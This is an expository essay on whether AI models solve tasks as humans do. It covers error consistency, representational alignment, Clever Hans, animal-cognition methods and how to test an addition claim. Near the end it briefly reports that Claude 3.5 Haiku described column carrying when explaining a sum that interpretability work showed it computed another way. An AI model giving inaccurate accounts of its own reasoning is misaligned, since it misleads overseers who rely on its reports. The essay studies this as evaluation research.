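Training ResNet-50 on the repainted photographs raised its share of shape answers to 81%. It also made the network more accurate on nearly all the distorted images that Geirhos and colleagues tried, such as noisy ones, though less accurate on blurred ones. The gain in robustness could have come from the more human-like preference for shape or from training on far more varied images. Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues separated the two effects in 2021 and concluded that the variety explained the robustness, while the preference for shape was a by-product.

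### Patterns that people can't see

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a network's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the patterns networks rely on in these cases are predictive, rather than meaningless quirks of the training data.

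In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers imperceptibly altered photographs of, say, cats until a network classified them as dogs. They then labelled the altered photographs "dog" and trained a new network on them. Nearly every label in this training set would look wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It must have learned something about real dogs from the invisible alterations, because the photographs visibly showed other animals.

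A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily spurious. The invisible patterns work on ordinary photographs but fail when someone tampers with the image, much as Go programs beat ordinary opponents but lose to the ring attack.

Later work limits the finding. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the invisible patterns are much less useful to networks that learn without labels. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns and instead exploit blind spots specific to one network. So a strange feature may be real information or a defect, and we can't tell which from its strangeness.

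### Do people and networks miss the same images?

Two solvers with the same accuracy may fail on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with *error consistency*, which is how often two solvers are right or wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the overlap expected by chance is

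$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

With $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the overlap that researchers observe, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose that a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right. The expected overlap is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and $\kappa$ depends on how many of their 20 mistakes they share:

| Images both get wrong | Images both get right | Observed overlap | κ |
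|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

On images with conflicting shape and texture, the average $\kappa$ was 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. It was no higher between people and CORnet-S (0.066), a network whose design imitates the visual system and which predicted brain activity unusually well. The $\kappa$ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks and people very likely use different strategies.

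This is probably right, though the measure has limits. A perfect solver makes no errors to compare, so $\kappa$ can't distinguish the school adder from the remainder solver. Geirhos and colleagues also treat consistent errors as necessary for a shared strategy, but that isn't quite true if errors are random slips. Two people who both add in columns and occasionally lose concentration could have a $\kappa$ near zero.

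Unequal accuracy also limits how high $\kappa$ can be. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Even if such a network failed on every image that a person missed, $\kappa$ could be no higher than about 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) finds that these accuracy gaps explain part of the low consistency between people and networks.

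Newer networks make errors more like people's than older networks did, but a difference remains. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared the errors of people and models on mildly and severely distorted images. Models that combine vision and language resembled people most consistently, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

Even a high $\kappa$ wouldn't show that a network is reliable, since it could fail often on the images that people find hard. Shared errors can also be a disadvantage. If the person and the network in the example check each other's work, they both miss 4 images when $\kappa$ is 0 and 12 when it is 0.5. A hospital that wants a second reader for its scans might therefore prefer a network whose mistakes differ from a doctor's, provided the doctor can tell which of them is right when they disagree.

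### Networks that sort the world as people do

Researchers can also compare which pictures people and networks treat as similar. A person who sees a dog, a wolf and a teapot will say the dog is more like the wolf. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, so researchers can check whether the dog's numbers are closer to the wolf's than to the teapot's. *Representational alignment* is how closely the similarities in a network's numbers match people's judgements.

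Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, began with a theoretical argument about a student who learns from a teacher's similarity judgements. If the two disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of judgements, each judgement gives the student this many bits of usable information:

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

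$C$ is 1 with perfect agreement, falls to about 0.53 with 10% disagreement, and reaches zero with 50%. It rises back to about 0.53 with 90% disagreement, because the student can reverse everything it receives from the teacher. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which moderately aligned models learn worst from a few examples.

They compared 491 networks with over 425,000 human judgements and found roughly this shape. It also appeared in tests of robustness, where these are the average scores of the five networks in each group:

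| Test | Most aligned | Average alignment | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The gaps are large, but the groups are small and may differ in other ways, including their accuracy on ordinary photographs. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for that accuracy across all 491 networks, a network's distance from average alignment, in either direction, had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.24 with these scores, accounting for about 2% to 6% of the variation. It accounted for about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. The theory also puts the worst point at 50% agreement, but the researchers looked for it at average alignment, which need not be 50%.

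They conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. "Sufficient" is rather strong for a correlation, but "not necessary" seems right, since the least aligned networks did better than those with average alignment on all three tests.

An intervention is better evidence than a correlation. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) adjusted a large "teacher" network to predict millions of human answers about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then had the teacher judge ten million new triplets and trained other networks to match its judgements.

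Before this training, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which have similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. The network's agreement with people rose from 36.1% to 65.7% on triplets that compared very different things, such as animals and vehicles. The networks also became more uncertain on the triplets that people took longer to judge.

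The models also became more reliable. Given one labelled example of each category, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They did better on tests where the training and test pictures show different kinds of the same thing, and gained up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that most networks misclassify.

This is the best evidence that making a network more human-like can make it more robust. But the networks also learned from a large teacher network, so comparing their scores before and after can't by itself show how much of the gain came from human judgements. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had already noticed that learning from another network tends to improve both alignment and learning from few examples.

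The tests also favour human-like networks because the correct answers are human categories. A network that has to recognise an unfamiliar breed as a dog will do better if it groups dogs as people do, because people decided what counts as a dog. Sucholutsky and Griffiths accept that this advantage may disappear in tasks such as predicting how proteins fold, where people have no useful intuitions to copy.

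### Robust networks that don't see as people do

If a model had to be human-like to be reliable, the most accurate and robust networks should also be the most human-like. For a while, better networks matched human and monkey vision more closely. But in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found on three benchmarks that this trend has levelled off, and in some cases reversed, as networks reached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that the networks may have adopted visual strategies primates don't use.

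Another method uses *metamers*, which are physically different images that produce the same response in some system. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated images that produced the same response as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. People and other networks often couldn't recognise the images matched at late stages, which suggests that much of what each network is insensitive to is specific to that network. A network's resistance to adversarial examples also didn't fully predict how recognisable its metamers were.

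The most direct test comes from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four networks already trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. For each pair of networks, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two classified differently, for instance one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels for pictures from a set of 1,008.

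People mostly agreed with one another, and the majority view predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. On each picture, two of the networks gave opposite answers and people chose between those answers, so exactly one network matched each person's choice. The average match rate across the four networks therefore had to be 50%, the same as guessing, but the experiment could still show whether one network was much closer to people than the others. None was, as their individual rates ranged only from 48.6% to 51.3%.

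Results from 17 other robust networks are more informative because these networks weren't used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attack better didn't agree with people more often, though with so few networks the study could have missed a moderate link. The pictures were chosen to make robust networks disagree with each other, so the gap between networks and people is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

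Reznik and colleagues point out that their networks hadn't failed at what they were trained for. That training makes a network's answers stable close to real photographs but does little to shape its answers to strange pictures further away. A network can therefore be robust in one sense and still separate lions from race cars differently from people. Anyone who wants to predict its behaviour has to say which sense of "robust" they mean.

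### Language models with human failings

Researchers have mostly studied whether language models' mistakes look human, not whether human-like models are more reliable. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models were inconsistent in similar ways on everyday reasoning problems. People's errors were too regular to be explained by guessing or inattention. A model that copies such errors becomes more human-like without becoming more reliable.

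The results also depend on what researchers compare. On ARC-style puzzles, where people and models misread rules in similar ways, LeGris and colleagues found that the order of the puzzle material affected models less than people, and less consistently. In mathematics, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models' errors clustered more tightly than people's. This counts against the argument about keystone sets, which depends on human misunderstandings being fewer and more structured than models'. But models may also write more uniformly, which could make their errors look more alike than they are.

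### Do hard tasks leave only one solution?

A different argument is that reliable models will become human-like anyway. In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the *contravariance principle*, under which the harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can solve it. Far fewer methods work for recognising thousands of objects from any angle and in any light than for telling red squares from blue ones, so a brain and a network that can both recognise those objects may have arrived at similar methods.

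Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear formula converts one's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match. Suppose that two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. Let $d$ be the number of units in the earlier layer of the first network, and $m$ the smallest number of units that any network of that design must really use there to solve the task. Then, under some technical conditions,

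$$\text{share of units that match} \ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}.$$

If the task needs 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of the layer's units must match. If the layer has 1,000 units, the guarantee falls to 8%. The theorem is therefore strong only when the network has few more units than the task needs.

A second theorem assumes alignment only at a late layer. If two *minimal* networks (roughly, ones with no redundant units) are weakly aligned there, their earlier layers almost always match too. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarity between networks and brains is probably inevitable for hard enough tasks. But they say researchers still have to find out whether real brains and networks are minimal, and whether learning leads them to the rare exceptions.

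Even if the assumptions hold, the argument does little to support requiring models to solve tasks the way people do. It implies that a model that solves the task will resemble people, so a tester who already knows that the model has solved it would learn nothing more by checking for the resemblance. If people solve the task imperfectly, a model that becomes better than people may have to move away from their method. That would fit what Linsley and colleagues found.

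In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that neural networks with different training data and goals, including some trained on images and others on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

The evidence is weaker than it first seemed. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are bigger. When they corrected for how high the scores would be by chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Two networks still tended to place the same pictures close to a given picture, but they did not agree on how close.

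Huh and colleagues describe the shared reality as a probability distribution over events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations couldn't converge on such a distribution because it isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the agreement between networks may come from shared spurious correlations. For example, two networks that both learned to associate cows with grass would agree with each other and make the same mistake.

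Partial convergence seems more likely. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that very different networks share a small set of dimensions along which they represent images, and that these dimensions best match human brain activity. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed its similarity to the brain. Networks can therefore share these dimensions with one another and with people but differ in the rest. A high brain-similarity score may mostly reflect the shared dimensions, and the peculiarities that Feather and colleagues found could lie in the others.

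### What does human-likeness add to a robustness test?

A company that wants a network to sort photographs in bad weather can test it on photographs taken in bad weather. Once it has done so, human-likeness is useful only if it improves the prediction for conditions that the company hasn't tested. If $R$ is the network's accuracy in those conditions, $M$ the robustness results so far and $H$ a measure of human-likeness, the question is whether

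$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid M, H] \ne \mathbb{E}[R \mid M].$$

None of these studies settles this question. Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for accuracy on ordinary photographs, which is a much weaker control than measured robustness. A better test, possible with their data, would be to predict each network's accuracy on sketches from its accuracy on the other two robustness tests, and then see whether adding alignment improves the prediction. The improvement would probably be small, since alignment accounted for only a few percent of the variation even under the weaker control.

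Solving items the way people do may be some evidence that a model is reliable, especially when people define the right answers. If two networks do equally well on every available test, but one groups lizards with animals and the other groups them with fruit, the first seems a safer choice for sorting wildlife photographs that neither has seen. Muttenthaler and colleagues' results support that choice. Those results would not justify choosing the first network if the second had done clearly better on photographs from the place where the network will be used.

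## What must evidence about the solving process show under each view?

A buyer who uses human-likeness as one clue to reliability needs only a rough measure of it. The claim that a model solves problems as people do requires much better evidence, while the claim that it gets sums right may require no evidence of human-likeness. The three positions on human-like solving lead to four claims, because the position that only results matter can support a claim about either items like those on the test or the whole target domain.

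| Claim | What evidence about the process must establish | What would refute the claim | What is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets items like these right | It had no access to the answers and used no forbidden route | Too many errors on fresh items of the same kind | Its method, if allowed; errors on other kinds of item |
| It gets reliable results across the target domain | The same, in every part of the domain | Too many errors in the domain, including errors that an opponent can provoke if the claim covers opponents | Whether the method is strange; errors outside the domain |
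| It has a general method | The same mechanism, or a known combination of mechanisms, produces right answers across the domain | A mechanism that must go wrong somewhere in the domain | Whether people use the method; slips with another cause |
| It solves items as people do | It matches people who have the skill at a named level, such as errors, concepts or steps | A clear mismatch at that level | A high score; differences at other levels |

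Even claims about results need some evidence about process, because a score is weak evidence for them if the model already had the answers. Discovering a leak removes the reason for believing such a claim, but the claim could still be true, so the tester has to retest the model with new items.

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the reasoning from a benchmark score into steps. *Generalization* goes from the test items to others drawn in the same way, *extrapolation* goes to related benchmarks, and *conceptualization* goes to a task in the abstract, such as image classification. Each step has conditions, but none concerns how the model works, beyond requiring that it be independent of the test data. These steps are enough to support claims about results, but a claim that the model uses a general method or a human-like process needs a further step.

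### A horse that seemed to add

Researchers who study animals and infants have long had to make that step without being able to ask their subjects for explanations. Their standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a German horse who became famous in 1904 for answering arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. Hans could do this even when his owner, Mr von Osten, was away, so a simple hoax seemed unlikely.

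*Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes a test in which von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the men repeated each test after telling each other their numbers. When Pfungst showed him numbers written on cards, Hans tapped 98% of them correctly if the questioner could see the card and 8% if nobody could.

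Someone who cares only about results could have stopped there. The repeated tests matter because they show that Hans was willing to answer and able to tap the right number, so his failures depended on what the questioner knew.

Pfungst then tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. With large blinders, the horse was right in 6% of the tests in which he couldn't see the questioner and 89% of those in which he could. An earlier experiment with smaller blinders was less clear, because in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. If Pfungst had counted those tests as "not seen", Hans would have appeared to get about half the problems right without seeing anyone. A control must therefore block the suspected cue completely, or the subject may seem not to need it.

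The cue was a movement of the head. After setting a problem, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst found that a questioner could even turn his back, though modern accounts often mention facial expressions. To check that head movements were the cue, Pfungst made them on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the horse had tapped 14 times, and Hans answered 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind had similar results.

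Testers can unintentionally give language models the answers, much as Hans's questioners did with their head movements. For example, a tester who asks "Are you sure?" only after a wrong answer reveals that the answer was wrong.

### Helping or bouncing?

Hans's questioners supplied his answers, but a subject can also respond to an accidental feature of the test itself. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recounts a dispute about whether infants prefer those who help others. In 2007, J. K. Hamlin and colleagues had infants watch a puppet show in which a circle with eyes tried to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in the other a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. Control experiments seemed to rule out simpler explanations, such as that infants like upward movement.

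In 2012, a group led by D. Scarf noticed that the climber bounced after the helper got it to the top, but not in the other scene. They made new versions in which the climber bounced at the top, at the bottom or in both places. The infants chose the character from the scene with the bouncing, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, their choices split evenly between the two characters.

Hamlin replied in 2015 that small changes in Scarf's puppet show may have kept the infants from seeing that the climber was trying to get somewhere. This is a serious problem for anyone who varies test items, because a variation that removes a suspected cue may also remove something the skill needs. Lewis and Mitchell faced a similar objection when they shuffled the alphabet in letter puzzles.

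In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell regards this as strong evidence against the original hypothesis. It also makes the argument about bouncing less important, because infants may not have the preference it was meant to explain. Testers of AI models could avoid unnecessary work by trying to replicate a surprising result before looking for the mechanism behind it.

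### Errors as signatures

Pfungst and Scarf each found a case in which two explanations predicted different results. When all the explanations predict success, researchers have to look at more than whether the subject succeeds. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this a many-to-one mapping problem because several thought processes can produce the same behaviour. They contrast *success testing*, which asks whether a subject solves a problem, with *signature testing*, which looks for the errors, biases and limits that a particular process would cause.

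Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues used a signature test on New Caledonian crows in *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?* (2016). Some crows that have learned to push down a platform with their beaks to release food will also drop a stone on it through a tube, without being trained to drop stones. They might understand that a falling weight exerts force, or they might just be trying to make something touch the platform. A crow that understands force should choose heavy objects. Neilands and colleagues offered twelve crows 15-gram blocks and blocks of the same size that weighed 1 gram, which was too light to release the food.

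Only two crows dropped a block without training. One dropped a single light block and gave up, and the other dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones. Crows that later learned to drop stones chose a heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials, so they could tell the difference once they knew it mattered. Neilands and colleagues conclude that New Caledonian crows don't attend to weight when they first start dropping objects, which suggests that they don't use an understanding of force. That conclusion is broad for evidence from essentially one bird, but the bird's behavior does suggest that a crow can find this solution without attending to weight.

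Failures can have causes other than the process under study. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) gives the example of apes that had to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. They learned much faster when they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. The paper therefore recommends comparing the errors and limits of species that succeed about equally often. The same advice suits comparisons between people and models, because if one is better at the task, that alone could explain a difference in their errors.

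### Which is bigger, B or F?

*Transitive inference* is the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". Researchers test it in animals by rewarding them with food for choosing A over B, B over C and so on, and then offering a new pair such as B and D. An animal can pass by working out the order or by choosing the item it associates more strongly with food.

*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* warns that similar scores don't imply similar processes, although it finds almost no evidence that pigeons solve complex tasks differently from monkeys. According to Drake University's *relational learning* page, damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, impaired transitive choices only in pigeons that weren't relying on associations with food. This suggests that even pigeons can differ from one another in how they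 make these choices, and that interfering with a mechanism can help reveal the differences.

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied methods from animal research to GPT-4o. They first gave it written comparisons and asked about pairs it hadn't seen together. In the last task, they had it choose between two words, told it after each choice whether it was correct, and then gave it new pairs. This task used neither "bigger" nor ">".

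| Task | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Three items, A against C | 100% |
| Seven animals in order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in the reverse of their real order | 78% |
| Seven unrelated words, learned from feedback | 40%, roughly chance |

Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no generalizable ability for transitive inference. Its success did depend heavily on the wording, but the last task is a doubtful test of the ability. If one word beats a second and the second beats a third, the first doesn't necessarily beat the third. In rock, paper, scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. A solver that reasons well about orders might not assume that the words have an order. Some animals do make this assumption, so the comparison with them is still interesting. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its results may not hold for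 current models.

The errors are more informative. People, pigeons and macaques find it easier to compare items that are far apart in the order, so comparing B and F is easier than comparing B and D. GPT-4o showed this *symbolic distance effect* in all six versions of the written task with seven items. The effect can't establish a human-like process, because pigeons show it too. It does count against the idea that GPT-4o links the statements one at a time, because B and F would then need more links and should be harder. But some of the effect may come from the ends of the list. With seven items, every pair that is five or six places apart includes the first or the last, and a solver can get those pairs right by remembering that the first item is always the biggest and the last is always the smallest.

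Rane and colleagues also suggest borrowing the word "functional" from animal research. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their young, and do so less often as the young grow up. Researchers call this "functional" teaching because it works as teaching does, whether or not the adults have any idea what the young know. Similarly, a tester could credit a model with functional addition if it passes every test of its answers, without making any claim about its method.

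### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell recommends much the same methods to AI researchers in six principles. She wants them to be aware of their tendency to see human traits in nonhumans, as when people mistake a terrified monkey's grin for a smile. She also wants them to design control experiments to test other explanations, vary the test items, be curious about mechanisms, and distinguish competence from performance. Finally, they should study the kinds of errors a model makes and be willing to publish negative results.

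One of her examples is a paper that found GPT-4 made more errors when the correct output was text it was less likely to have seen in training, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. A model with this weakness would do worse on sums whose totals rarely appear in print, regardless of the number of carries. This pattern would be useful evidence of how the model adds, because column addition gives no reason to expect it.

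A tester doesn't need all six principles for every claim. Someone who claims only that a model does well on similar items can ignore mechanisms but still needs controls.

### The addition test, from claim to verdict

Suppose a model has solved all 200 three-digit sums on the addition test, and its developer claims it can add whole numbers of up to fifty digits. The model might be any of the four solvers that could get this score, or the more careful rule-of-thumb solver, which checks six columns for a carry instead of two.

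The tester first has to exclude leaked answers. Pfungst's control is easy to copy. Two colleagues each choose a number, and nobody works out the total until the model has answered. The memoriser fails this test. If the developer claims that the model adds unaided, the tester also has to switch off any calculator the model can use.

Next, the tester sets 300 random sums, with the length of the numbers chosen at random from one to fifty digits. If the model's failure rate on such sums is $p$, the probability that it makes no mistakes is

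$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

The chance of making no mistakes falls to 5% when the error rate $p$ is about 0.0099. So if the model makes no mistakes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1% of such sums. The ordinary rule-of-thumb solver gets about 9% of them wrong and would make around 28 mistakes on the test, so a result with no mistakes rules it out.

The figure of 1% applies only to this mix of sums. If all 300 sums had four digits, the rule-of-thumb solver would have about a one in four chance of a perfect score. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that even a close imitation of a test can be harder than the original. When researchers collected a new set of photographs for the image benchmark ImageNet by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, although their ranking stayed the same.

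The calculation also assumes that the sums are independent. A tester who writes ten sums and makes 30 trivial variations of each, by swapping the two numbers or rewording the question, may learn little more than from the original ten. With ten independent successes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%.

A random sample is unlikely to reveal the careful solver's failures, because it fails on only about one of these sums in 120,000. The tester therefore searches for them. One way is to write sums in which a carry starts in the last column and passes through one column that adds up to nine, then sums in which it passes through two, then three, and so on. This takes about fifty sums, such as 4,444,444,445 + 5,555,555,555. The careful solver fails once there are six such columns. Solvers that use other methods can fail on other sums. A remainder solver that used too few primes would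 fail on large totals, so the tester should also include the largest numbers in the domain.

This search can find mistakes that a random sample would almost always miss. It can't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the tester chose the sums for their difficulty. It also depends on guessing how a solver might go wrong, although an automated search can find failures nobody had thought of, as one did in Go.

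The school adder and the remainder solver pass all these tests. If the tester can look inside the model and finds what seem to be remainders, the tester can change one and see how the answer changes. For 347 + 285, the remainders of the total on division by 2, 7, 11 and 13 are 0, 2, 5 and 8. If the tester changes the 8 to a 9, a remainder solver should answer 1,556 instead of 632, because 1,556 is the only total below 2,002 that fits the new remainders. If the model works in columns, the tester can instead remove the carry out of the ones column, and the answer should become 622.

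| Solver | Fresh three-digit sums | 300 random sums | Long carries | Changing the remainder for 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | fails | fails | fails | no such part |
| Rule-of-thumb solver | passes | about 28 mistakes | fails | no such part |
| Careful rule-of-thumb solver | passes | almost certainly passes | fails | no such part |
| School adder | passes | passes | passes | no such part |
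| Remainder solver | passes | passes | passes | gives the predicted wrong answer |

A predicted wrong answer is strong evidence that the remainders produce the model's answers, much as Hans's 14 taps showed that he was following the questioner's head. The tester should repeat the experiment with longer numbers, because the model might use remainders for short sums and another method for long ones. If the change has no effect, the model may not use the remainders, or another mechanism may have corrected the answer.

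Suppose the model passes every test and gives the predicted wrong answers at every length the tester tries. Someone who cares only about results can accept the developer's claim, and could have before anyone looked inside the model. Someone who requires a general method can accept it too, with better reason to expect right answers to sums nobody has tried. But the model still doesn't add by the same steps as people, and further scores wouldn't change that.

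### Explanations, decoded parts and untested sums

Asking the model how it adds would be easier, but Mitchell calls stated rules only a first approximation to the mechanism. Models are trained on many descriptions of column addition and can repeat one however they actually add. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one.

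Decoding a model's internal activity can also mislead by revealing information the model doesn't use. If a model adds the way schools teach, a researcher who looks for the total's remainder on division by 2 will find it, because the last digit shows whether the total is odd or even. But the model never uses that remainder to add. Changing a suspected part of the process and checking whether the answer changes is therefore better evidence than finding that part.

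Testers can't check every pair of fifty-digit numbers, because there are about 10<sup>100</sup> of them. If a model failed on only one pair, a tester would almost certainly never find it. A mathematical proof can establish that the remainder method works for every pair. We can still only predict that the model will follow that method on a pair nobody has tried, although the interventions support this prediction much better than the original 200 sums did.
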